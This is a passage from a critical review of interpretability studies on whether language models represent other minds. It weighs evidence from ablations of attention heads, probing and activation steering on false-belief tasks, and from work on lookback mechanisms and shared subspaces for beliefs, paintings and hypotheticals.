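Their own explanation goes through the way a model encodes the order of words. An attention head computes a query vector q for the current token and a key vector k for each token up to that point. The larger the dot product q · k, the more attention that token gets. Most recent models add information about position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits q and k into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair. For a token at position p, pair m turns by the angle

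p × b^(−2m/d)

where d is the length of the vectors and b is a large constant. Since queries and keys both turn, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text. With b = 10,000 and d = 128, the first pair turns by one radian per token and the last by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

In models with RoPE, a few slowly rotating pairs of dimensions have much larger activations than the rest. In Llama-3-8B, the selected parameters in the query and key matrices cluster in the rows that produce these large activations. The parameters there are also unusually large, so replacing them with the matrix average changes them a lot.

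The perturbation then disturbs the model's attention sink. Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, which seems to absorb attention not needed elsewhere. At positions where the sink shifted, the angle between the query and the first token's key grew from 66.5° to 69.2°. The vectors also became slightly shorter, and together these changes cut the dot product by roughly a fifth. Some of the first token's attention moves to other tokens, and in one example a head that had attended to words like "the" and "of" began to attend to commas. Wu and colleagues conclude that this damages the model's understanding of language and, as a result, its theory of mind.

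That chain would harm many abilities, and most of the perturbed models did get worse at repeating a passage word for word. The measure counts how many of the passage's tokens appear anywhere in the output, so it ignores their order and probably understates the damage. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also fell in most models. They fell more on business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on global facts and school mathematics, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of a link to social reasoning. But spotting a logical fallacy doesn't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs, and answering questions about global facts depends more on what the model has memorised than on reading the prompt carefully. The three models that lost about 30 points or more on false-belief tests also had the three largest rises in perplexity, between 16% and 21%.

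Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, reached the same large activations without studying theory of mind at all. They replaced the largest query and key values with an average while the model processed the prompt. In Llama-3-8B:

| Task | Intact | Largest values replaced | Smallest values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
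| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.9% | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| Finding a 12-digit key in a text | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Judging film reviews | 95.4% | 11.0% | 95.4% |
| Facts about cities | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.4% |

The model could still recall most stored facts, but its performance collapsed on tasks that depend on the prompt. A score of 11% on a two-way judgement is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Every false-belief question depends on the prompt, because answering it requires details from the story, such as where Maxi left his chocolate.

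The two teams disagree about what the large activations carry. Wu and colleagues say disturbing them breaks the encoding of position. Jin and colleagues argue that slowly turning pairs contain little information about position and mostly carry meaning. "Parameters for attending to the prompt" is therefore a safer description than "parameters for position". Both fit the results better than "parameters for theory of mind".

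Jamba-1.5-Mini, the only model in the table without RoPE, is meant to confirm the link. Its average rose from 61.8% to 63.4%, and no value of κ lowered it. Jin and colleagues found that it also lacks the large activations. But Jamba combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running state, so it differs from the other models in much more than position encoding. It does show that a model can reach a similar score without RoPE.

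After *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in August 2025, Stevens Institute of Technology issued a press release, *Mind Readers* (2025). It describes the parameters as a small, specialised set of connections for social reasoning. In it, Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The preprint supports the weaker claim that social reasoning fails when attention to the text fails.

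### Belief heads in Pythia

Mechanist is an AI system that forms hypotheses about other models and tests them, with agents that run on Claude Opus 4.7. For its study of belief, it used statements that contradict something the model already knows. In one example, the model reads that James believes Los Angeles is hosting the 2026 World Cup final. The prompt then ends in one of two ways:

> In reality, the final is held in …
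>
> James thinks the final is held in …

The right answers are New Jersey and Los Angeles. Wang and colleagues call the two questions "personal belief" and "attributed belief", but "reality question" and "belief question" are clearer names. A third type of question is about the fact and doesn't mention James. The model's answer is whichever of the two places it gives the higher probability.

Mechanist scored parameters by their squared gradients, combined the scores for each attention head, and excluded heads that mattered for recalling facts. It then set the outputs of the top heads to zero. A set of heads counted as located only if it passed several tests. Accuracy on the target question had to fall by at least 30 points, and by at least two standard deviations more than with random heads. The other two question types could lose at most 10 points, and perplexity could rise by at most 5%.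 (Ten of the fourteen models in Wu and colleagues' table exceed that last limit.)

Pythia-1B passed with one head for belief questions, number 1 in layer 4, and three heads for reality questions in layers 7, 9 and 12. Without the layer-4 head, accuracy on belief questions fell from 86% to 34%. Without the other three, accuracy on reality questions fell from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on belief questions rose to 100%. In both cases perplexity stayed below 8.3, compared with 7.96 before. This has the form of a double dissociation, but it's easier to interpret as the share of questions that the model answers with the fact, New Jersey in the example:

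| | Reality questions | Belief questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78% | 14% | 64 points |
| Layer-4 head off | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Three later heads off | 21% | 0% | 21 points |

Without the layer-4 head, the model gives almost the same answers whichever question it gets. Without the three later heads, it nearly always repeats what James believes. These effects are large and much more selective than those of Wu and colleagues' perturbation.

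It is less clear that the heads play any role in theory of mind. The prompt mentions only Los Angeles, so a model can answer the belief question by repeating the one city it has seen. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) measured how much this shortcut can raise a model's score. On questions about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned one possible answer and 28% when it mentioned two.

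The layer-4 head must do more than simple copying, though. If it only copied, removing it should also have made the model answer "Los Angeles" less often on reality questions, but the rate rose slightly, from 22% to 29%. The head's contribution therefore depends on the question. It might respond to the word "thinks" or to the repeated name "James", and neither would require a representation of what James believes. A version of the false-photograph test could help, in which a poster gives Los Angeles as the location of the final and the model is asked where the final is according to the poster. If removing the head hurts performance as much there as on belief questions, its role is not specific to minds. The purely factual questions can't rule out a more general role, because they contain no conflicting statement for the head to use.

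Mechanist found a single head for belief questions in each of seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen2.5 families, always in the first six layers. In the two smallest Qwen models, it was in the first layer. A head there receives only the embeddings of the words, so it can combine "James" with "believes" but can't pass on a belief computed in earlier layers. The heads for reality questions were more spread out, and Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B relied on the top 25 together.

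Heads that matter for one task may also matter for others, which is another reason for caution. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five heads of GPT-2 small that mattered most for repeating a sequence of words, four of them in the first two layers. On new sequences, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the selected five. But zeroing the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct answers in arithmetic by about 0.27. The difference between the damage to copying and to arithmetic was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat of the experiment gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). GPT-2 small got no sums right even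 with all its heads intact, so accuracy alone would have missed the damage to arithmetic.

Mechanist also amplified the belief heads instead of removing them. A probe classified each question as one of the three types, and Mechanist then amplified the matching heads. On new facts, accuracy rose by 8.8 points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 points from a hint in the prompt. The gain was largest in Pythia-410M, at 15.3 points, although Mechanist had failed to locate belief heads cleanly in that model. Amplifying a head can evidently improve answers even when ablation doesn't single it out. The probe also contributes by identifying which kind of answer the question needs, and phrases such as "In reality" make that easy.

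### Following the heads through training

Mechanist repeated the ablations on copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in its training, from step 2,000 to step 143,000. Accuracy on belief questions was already high at step 2,000, while accuracy on reality questions rose later and more slowly. As training went on, removing the layer-4 head lowered accuracy on belief questions by increasing amounts, and removing the other three heads eliminated the later gains on reality questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the heads form alongside the abilities they support.

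That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect of an ablation at step t is

effect(t) = intact accuracy(t) − ablated accuracy(t)

If a model fails without some component at every stage of training, its score without that component stays roughly constant, so the measured effect of removing it rises and falls with the intact model's ability. This would be just as true of the embedding layer. Heads selected for their importance in a finished model are also likely to have become more important during training.

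The order of events during training is more informative. A model that always repeats the stated answer gets every belief question right and every reality question wrong. So if Pythia first learned to copy and only later learned when not to, we would expect it to succeed early on belief questions, as it did. The layer-4 head became more important after Pythia could already answer most belief questions, so the early success probably depended less on that head.

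Tracking heads through training is more informative when it includes comparison heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this in a study of how Pythia-14M handles words with several meanings. It selected heads in layer 3 whose attention to the clarifying word grew as the model got better at telling the meanings apart, and used other heads in the same layer as controls. Removing the selected heads reduced performance. At step 2,000, removing two together did much more damage than removing either one, which suggests that each could partly compensate for the loss of the other.

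Attention sinks can mislead here too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked Pythia's heads by their effect on the probability of the right token and found that many of the top heads, especially in early checkpoints, behaved as sinks. It discards any head whose attention to the first token grows for every query between the checkpoints before and after an ability appears. Wang and colleagues don't report using this filter, so some of the growing effect of their belief heads could come from sinks forming during the same period.

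## Can a model's representation of beliefs be read and steered?

Mechanist searched for heads that a model's answers depend on. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) had earlier looked for heads whose activations reveal what a character believes. Steering those heads changed the model's answers, and later work raised the scores much further. But a score can rise either because the model tracks beliefs better or because steering has shifted its bias between the two possible answers.

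### Reading a character's belief

The stories come from BigToM, a benchmark of 200 story templates that its creators filled in with GPT-4. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues added a statement about the pitcher to each version, which gives four cases:

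| Does Noor see the swap? | "The pitcher contains …" | True according to Noor | True in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | oat milk | Yes | No |

For every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, one probe was trained to predict what was true in reality and another to predict what the character believed, both from the activations at the last token. Probes on many heads could predict what was true in reality, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Most probes did no better than guessing at what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did, and the best of them averaged 78.3%.

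The lower figure is more impressive because neither "sees" nor "almond" alone predicts Noor's view, which depends on the combination. In the Maxi pair, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "watches". A linear rule that uses the two facts separately can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The best head only just exceeds 75%, but it does about equally well on true-belief stories (81%) and false-belief ones (76%), whereas a rule that gets three of the four cases right would do better on one kind than the other. The head therefore probably carries some information that the model has already combined.

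Reality may be easier to read simply because a statement's wording predicts whether it is true. Most events in these stories are mishaps, so a statement that a net is torn or that flowers have wilted is usually true. A text-only baseline would show how much this helps.

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) repeated the probing on the residual stream, instead of single heads, in twelve models: Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version, and six Pythia models. Probes for reality reached 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, which fits the suspicion that probes may be picking up on wording. Probes for the character's belief reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Chat training raised accuracy at the best layer by 20 points in the 7B Llama model, 11 in the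 13B and 5 in the 70B.

Two controls make it unlikely that the probes simply memorised their training examples. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. Probes trained on only the few directions along which the activations vary most, which have fewer weights to memorise with, generally kept most of their accuracy. The probes could still be relying on cues in the wording.

The probes were sensitive to the prompt. Accuracy on the character's belief generally fell when Bortoletto and colleagues put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help. Spelling out the character's initial belief did help. Accuracy on reality stayed at about 95% or higher with all of these prompts. The researchers conclude that models' representations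 of other people's beliefs are brittle. Another possibility is that the model still has the belief but no longer represents it in the same form at the last token, the only place the probes read. Format also affects models' behaviour. Van Duijn and colleagues report that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but can fail after simple changes to the format.

### Steering towards the right answer

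To steer Mistral, Zhu and colleagues selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each one along its probe's direction, in proportion to how much its activations normally vary that way. They tried a direction for each of the two labels, and a "joint" direction from a probe that distinguishes all four cases. The joint direction points towards the last row of the table, where the statement is true for the character and false in reality. They then asked what the character believes, with two lettered options:

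| Steering | True belief | False belief | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random directions | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect, so the joint direction matters. Its effect was also fairly specific, since the MMLU score stayed within 0.2 points of the original. But steering in the direction that best matches the idea of a character's belief had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger representation of reality overrides it.

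The design of the four cases suggests another explanation. A statement is false in reality exactly when it names the original state, here oat milk. Pushing away from "true in reality", or along the joint direction, may therefore just push the model towards the original state. The character-only direction favours neither state, because Noor believes the original state holds in one version and the new state holds in the other. This explanation correctly predicts which directions work.

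It also predicts the successful transfers. Steering Mistral along the joint direction from these questions raised its accuracy at predicting the character's next action in false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. On ToMi, the benchmark of moved objects, it raised false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, but overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. In all these false-belief items, the right answer follows from the original state.

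Bortoletto and colleagues instead applied contrastive activation addition to the residual stream, pairing correct with incorrect completions of each story. This raised the joint score in Llama-2-13B-chat from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% under Zhu and colleagues' method. The same vector raised the joint score from 38% to 54% on questions about the character's next action, and from 31% to 87% on "backward" questions, which require inferring the belief from what the character does.

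The team compared steering with no steering, but not with steering along random vectors. Steering also improved scores on a control task in which the event changes nothing relevant, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. This suggests that steering doesn't cause general damage, but it doesn't rule out that steering pushes the model's answers towards the original state, which is also the right answer in the control task.

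### Better tracking or a shifted preference?

Suppose a model's log-odds for "oat milk" over "almond milk" are −3 when Noor sees the swap and −1 when she doesn't. The model distinguishes the two versions but answers "almond milk" both times. A vector that adds 2 to both log-odds makes them −1 and +1, so both answers are now right. The joint score has risen, but the gap between the versions is still 2, and better tracking of Noor's belief would widen it. If the vector adds 4 instead, the model answers "oat milk" both times.

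Zhu and colleagues don't report these gaps, but the two accuracies allow a rough estimate. If the log-odds in each version follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves in standard deviations is

d = z(true-belief accuracy) + z(false-belief accuracy)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Steering along the joint direction changed Mistral's d from 1.2 to 1.4, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 stories. Starting from the scores with random steering (97% and 33%), a pure shift that lowers true-belief accuracy to 85% would raise false-belief accuracy to 66%, exactly the observed figure. Starting from the unsteered scores, it would raise it to 57%. A shifted preference can therefore explain most or all of the gain.

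A uniform push towards one state can't explain the result for Llama-2-13B-chat, where d rose from 1.1 to 3.4, because it would not raise both accuracies to 94% or more.

A model can also favor one answer letter. Zhu and colleagues list every answer that changed. Both versions of 16 stories appear in that list, and for each story the correct option has the same letter in both versions. A model that always answers "a" would then get both versions of some stories right and both versions of the others wrong. Its joint score would equal its accuracy, although a joint score normally gives no credit for fixed answers.

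In Bortoletto and colleagues' baselines, Llama-2-7B without steering scored exactly 44% on true beliefs, false beliefs and both together in all three tasks. Its chat version scored 56%, 56% and 55% on the same measures in two of the tasks. The most likely explanation is that each model nearly always picked the same answer letter, but the two models favoured different letters.

The three published scores are enough to sort the stories into four groups. If a model gets only the true-belief version right, it has usually named the new state both times. If it gets only the false-belief version right, it has usually named the original state both times. Getting both wrong is typical of a fixed letter or of answers that the grader can't recognise. The table shows the percentage of stories in each group before and after steering, with the joint direction for Mistral and DeepSeek and with contrastive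 activation addition for the Llama models:

| Model and question | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, belief | 31 → 58 | 64 → 27 | 2 → 8 | 3 → 7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief | 37 → 38 | 36 → 25 | 10 → 36 | 17 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B, backward belief | 16 → 41 | 75 → 20 | 6 → 3 | 3 → 36 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, belief | 55 → 57 | 1 → 13 | 1 → 15 | 43 → 15 |
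| Llama-2-13B-chat, belief | 47 → 91 | 37 → 6 | 9 → 3 | 7 → 0 |

DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but its joint score rose by only one point. In many more stories, the model named the original state regardless of what the character saw. In Llama-2-7B-chat, both accuracies rose by about 15 points but the joint score rose by only 2, because the gains on the two versions came in different stories.

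Even a large rise in the joint score can be misleading. On backward questions, steering raised Mistral's joint score from 16% to 41%, but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 61% while false-belief accuracy rose only from 22% to 44%. The average of the two fell to 52.5%, close to guessing. After steering, the model got both versions wrong in 36% of stories, so it may have been picking a letter or giving unusable answers.

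In the printed answers to the ordinary belief questions, steering made Mistral get 33 more false-belief items right. The answers changed to "a" about as often as to "b", so a preference for one letter didn't cause the gain. In 13 of the 33, however, the unsteered model had already written the right belief after the wrong letter, so steering corrected only the letter. For example, when asked about Carlos, who hasn't seen a fox steal his eggs, the unsteered model answered "a) Carlos believes the nest contains eggs", although option a was that the fox had stolen them.

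Ten of Mistral's true-belief answers changed from right to wrong. Seven switched to the original state, and the other three gave the correct letter in a form that the grader apparently rejected. Of DeepSeek's 59 changed answers across both kinds of story, 56 went from "b" to "a".

Llama-2-13B-chat remains the best case for a real improvement. After steering, its answers follow what the character saw in 91% of stories, and a bias toward one state or one answer letter could not produce that result. It is less certain that steering created this ability. The model may already have tracked the belief but failed to match it to a letter, as Mistral did with Carlos's eggs. It may also have represented both the belief and reality but reported the wrong one. Steele and colleagues found that models store a value, such as a colour, separately from the choice between belief and reality, and that an intervention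 can switch this choice without changing the value.

Some further tests would separate the explanations, all with the steering switched on:

| Test | Better tracking | Shifted preference |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log-odds in the two versions | The gap widens | Both move by about the same amount |
| Swap the order of the options | The answer still names the right belief | A preference for a letter gives the same letter, so the named belief changes |
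| Ask what is really in the pitcher | The answer is still "almond milk" | A preference for the original state gives "oat milk" more often |

Running the same tests on the unsteered model would show how much of the ability the model had before steering, if the tests were scored by the probability of each full answer instead of the probability of its letter.

### Does emotional processing explain the gain?

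In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2026) investigated what changes inside a model when steering helps. They applied contrastive activation addition to Gemma-3-4B and tested the model on 1,000 two-option false-belief items. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

Steering turned 217 wrong answers into right ones (32% of the wrong answers), which means it also turned about 75 right answers into wrong ones (23% of the right answers). If steering had only made the answers more random, the two rates would be about equal, so it does push somewhat in the right direction. But without matching true-belief stories, the result could be either the start of better belief tracking or a weaker preference for the new state. BigToM has 200 templates, so the 1,000 items probably include several versions of the same stories. Chulo and Joshi built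 the steering vector from 752 examples of the same type, and they don't report keeping the stories in those examples separate from the stories in the 1,000 items.

Chulo and Joshi then trained 45 probes for "cognitive actions", such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion. They used Gemma to generate the training data, 700 short first-person narratives for each action. For each test item, they counted how many layers from 10 to 20 each probe detected its action in, with and without steering. With steering, the probe for perceiving emotions detected that action in an average of 1.73 more layers according to the results section, or 2.23 more according to the abstract. The average for the questioning probe fell by 1.24 layers. They conclude that emotional understanding, rather than analytical reasoning, mediates the model's success.

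"Mediates" is a causal claim that steering increases emotional processing, which in turn improves the answers. Chulo and Joshi found only that the probe readings and accuracy both changed under the same intervention. The probe differences are averages over all 1,000 items, and steering didn't change whether the answer was correct on about 700 of them. The paper doesn't show that emotion probes rose more on the 217 items that steering corrected than on the 75 that it made wrong.

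The probes could even rise without any change in processing. They built the steering vectors for layers 14 to 30, which overlap with the layers that the probes read. Adding αv to the activations changes a linear probe's score before the sigmoid as follows:

w · (h + αv) + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

The last term is the same for every story. If the vector happens to point partly along the emotion probe's weights, the probe's score rises whether or not the model processes emotions. Adding random vectors of equal size would show how much any perturbation of that size changes the probes' scores, but the study doesn't include this control. The probes were also trained on first-person narratives, so they may respond differently to third-person multiple-choice questions.

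The case for emotion in particular is weak even if the probes work as intended. The probe for generating hypotheses, which the study classes as creative, rose by 1.63, almost as much as the probe for perceiving emotions. On average, the creative probes rose at least as much as the emotional ones. A caption also lists "noticing" among the emotional actions that increased, although the study's taxonomy classes it as analytical.

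To test whether steering works through emotional processing, an experiment would have to block that route. A researcher could steer the model while holding the part of each activation that lies along the emotion probes' directions at its unsteered value, using the same kind of subspace exchange as in distributed alignment search. Suppose steering normally raises the joint score by 14 points. If the gain fell to 3 points with the emotion directions held fixed, but stayed near 14 with an equal number of directions from other probes held fixed, much of the effect would depend on the emotion directions. The researcher could then push the activations along the emotion directions alone. If emotional processing causes the improvement, this should recover most of the gain on false-belief items without lowering accuracy on their true-belief twins.

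## Are the mechanisms found specific to reasoning about minds?

Steering can change a model's answers about beliefs without showing how the model gets from a story to an answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process through the 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Most of the steps it identifies would also work for questions unrelated to minds.

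### Looking up what Bob believes

Their stories have two characters and two containers. This one is retold briefly:

> Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque. What does Bob believe the bottle contains?

The prompt also includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or saw, and that otherwise the answer is "unknown". So Bob believes the bottle contains beer, and his belief about the cup is "unknown".

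A transformer processes the story before the question, so it has to store details without any sign of which ones it will need. Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism it uses a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. It stores one copy (the address) at an earlier token, next to useful information (the payload), and moves the other copy (the pointer) to a later token. Because the copies match, an attention head at the later token attends to the address and brings the payload forward.

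The model answers the question about Bob in four steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are the second.
2. At the token "beer", it stores the labels of Bob and the bottle as addresses. The payload next to them is the label "first drink".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so their labels reach the last token of the prompt as pointers. They match the addresses at "beer", and attention brings back "first drink".
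4. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "beer", and this time attention brings back the word "beer".

The idea that the model retrieves a label and then a word leads to an unusual prediction, which the team tested with interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories.

Suppose the question in the original story is about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the right answer is the first drink. The experimenter copies the last token's activations from the source run into the original run. If they contain the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the label "first drink", it should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either story.

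The model consistently answered "beer" with activations from layers 34 to 52, and answered "tea" in all 80 cases with activations from after layer 56. It therefore replaces the label with the word between layers 52 and 56. A direction that only favoured one drink could not explain both results.

Similar exchanges located the earlier steps:

| Activations exchanged | Layers with the predicted effect | What they carry |
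|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drink tokens held fixed | 20–34 | The original ordering labels |
| The two drink tokens | 33–38 | The addresses and the drink's label |
| The last token | 34–52 | The label of the right drink |
| The last token | After 56 | The word itself |

In the first row, the drink tokens must be held fixed. Otherwise the exchange changes the address and the pointer together, so they still match and the answer stays the same.

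The team used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was right about 95% of the time on stories of this kind. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer in size to the models in most ablation studies, was right 72% of the time.

### When Bob can see Carla

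If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, in which it gives the sentence about visibility its own label, keeps one copy of the label at that sentence and sends another to the tokens that follow.

To test this, they took activations from a story in which the character can see the other's actions and put them into one in which he can't. Replacing the activations for the visibility sentence at layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Replacing those for the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement changed the answer alone, but making both together did. We would expect this if a pointer in one place has to match an address in the other.

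The payload of this lookback is less certain, but it may be Carla's ordering label, which would let the model treat her actions as known to Bob. Two-character stories can't settle this, because "what Carla did" and "what everyone else did" are the same. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer correctly when nobody saw anyone else, but none consistently handled statements about who could see whom.

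The team also found signs of the same mechanism in BigToM, the benchmark with Noor and her oat milk. The label and the word appeared at the last token in nearly the same layers, but in substantially different subspaces. So researchers may not be able to find one "belief subspace" and reuse it, even between two sets of belief questions.

### Labels that predate the belief stories

The first two lookbacks would work just as well for answering "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The restaurant stories also contain no false beliefs. Each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it, and the prompt specifies when each applies. BigToM contains false beliefs, but its stories are too irregular for the full set of interventions.

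Researchers had already found such labels in texts that don't involve beliefs. Given a text in which a cup is blue and a bowl is green, a model has to keep each colour with its object. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models do this with matching vectors, and that vectors estimated on one task can work on another. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) then found a small subspace that mainly encodes order and determines which attribute goes with which entity. Prakash and colleagues took the idea of ordering labels from that work. These findings are also consistent with evidence that disabling supposed theory-of-mind units damages entity tracking.

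Order alone may not be enough to retrieve the right entity in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) investigates how retrieval by position fails as a text introduces more groups of entities, and proposes two other retrieval mechanisms. One finds the group by the entity named in the question, and the other uses a pointer to the answer word itself. A story with two characters may therefore show only the simplest case of retrieval.

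### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

Maxi's chocolate has one location in reality and another in his belief. A cup can likewise have one colour in reality and another in a painting:

> In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether a model handles beliefs, hypotheticals, fiction and the past in the same way. Formal semantics treats these separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead saw them as one operation, in which a sentence opens a "mental space" where things can have different properties.

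The team worked with three models of about 3 billion parameters. Using distributed alignment search, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace to switch the model's answer from the real colour to the colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical. They then exchanged activations in the same subspace, without retraining it, on items about beliefs, paintings and the past. The transfer index measures how well this works:

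index = (switch rate in other contexts − random rate) / (switch rate in the training context − random rate)

The random rate comes from exchanging a random eight-dimensional subspace. If the trained subspace switches 100% of answers in its own context and 83% in others, and a random one switches 37%, the index is (83 − 37)/(100 − 37), or about 0.73. An index of 0 means the trained subspace does no better than a random one, and 1 means full control.

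| Model | Training context | Other contexts | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

The team decided in advance to count transfer of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. All three models reached this threshold overall, but only Pythia did so in every run. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals or possibilities was slightly better than is usual between different kinds of context, so belief was not a special case. Painting was, if anything, the exception, because subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

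Ordinary steering did no better than chance in Qwen. Steering with the difference between the model's average activations in the two contexts switched 48% of answers, while 20 random directions of the same length switched between 16% and 58%, with the best strength for each chosen in the same way. In another check, three random draws at a single layer ranged from 2% to 57%, so a single draw would have been an unreliable baseline. The learned subspaces did much better, and four dimensions were enough to switch every answer in all three models.

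The simplicity of the items limits what the index can show, though. Each contains only two colours, so a subspace could transfer well by encoding "use the colour that isn't real" without encoding which context the question is about. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the switches for two non-real contexts, such as a belief and a painting, can be separated. In larger models, they found separate switches for what someone used to believe and what that person believes now, and training on either one gave no control over the other. The "one mechanism" may therefore be several switches of the same type.

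Naming a colour is also different from reasoning with it. In another test, Qwen had to assign blue and green things to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. A subspace trained to change the colour that Qwen named did so every time, but never changed the person it chose. A different subspace changed the person every time and the named colour in 32% of cases. Controlling the colour that the model says Alice believes a cup to be may therefore provide little evidence about how it would predict what she does with the cup.

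### Necessary for belief questions, but not about beliefs

In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues tested both the store that holds a colour and the separate switch between belief and reality. A subspace trained to change the model's answer about what colour Anna believes the cup to be also changed its answer about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of the usual effect. If the store is necessary for answering belief questions, it is presumably necessary for questions about reality too. Yet a probe at the same token classified with 100% accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, so probing alone might have suggested that the store was specific to belief.

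The switch looks more promising. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the directions for selecting the believed colour cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0% and moved the answers towards the real colour. Removing the corresponding directions for reality, or random ones, left belief answers almost unchanged. This effect is large and selective by the usual standards of ablation.

But the ablation is selective only in comparison with questions about reality. If the results from the smaller models carry over to OLMo, it would also ruin answers about what a painting shows. The switch would then be necessary for belief questions but not specific to them, because it would serve any context other than plain fact. Researchers could test this by removing the belief directions from OLMo and asking it about paintings.

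Inferring what a character believes from what she sees is a better candidate for something specific to minds. When a text said what Anna believed, adding a sentence about what she could see almost never changed the answer. When the model had to infer a belief from which of two painters the character had watched, switching the painter changed the answer in about 99% of cases. The model evidently does something extra when it has to infer the belief.

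Even here, part of the mechanism is shared with reasoning about things other than minds. In Qwen2.5-14B, a subspace trained on inferred beliefs almost fully controlled inferred facts about paintings. This finding only concerns where the model stores the result of the inference. Steele and colleagues changed the text to show that the inference depends on sight, but they did not locate the circuit that performs it.

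### An ability made of general parts

A model could still have theory of mind if the parts it uses are shared with other tasks. To answer the question about Maxi, a model needs to record where the chocolate is and who was in the kitchen, keep two locations apart, and select the one that the question asks for. The parts that do this all have other uses. On this view, they make up theory of mind because they work together so that what Maxi saw determines which location the model gives for him.

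*On Emergent Social World Models* calls the sharing of mechanisms between theory of mind and pragmatics "functional integration", as opposed to "functional specialisation". Training may favour sharing because reusing one mechanism is more efficient than learning two. Brain imaging suggests that the two abilities also overlap somewhat in people, and few would conclude from this that people lack either one.

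This reply could excuse almost any negative result, since every ability uses general parts. It becomes testable once someone specifies the parts and predicts what happens when a connection between them breaks. Prakash and colleagues did this for the ordering labels when they predicted the answer "beer". For theory of mind, the natural test is to block attention from the question to the sentence about what Bob can see. This should lower accuracy on questions about his beliefs but not on "What did Bob put in the bottle?". As with Pythia's belief heads, the test also needs a control without a mind, such as a question about what a security camera's footage shows.

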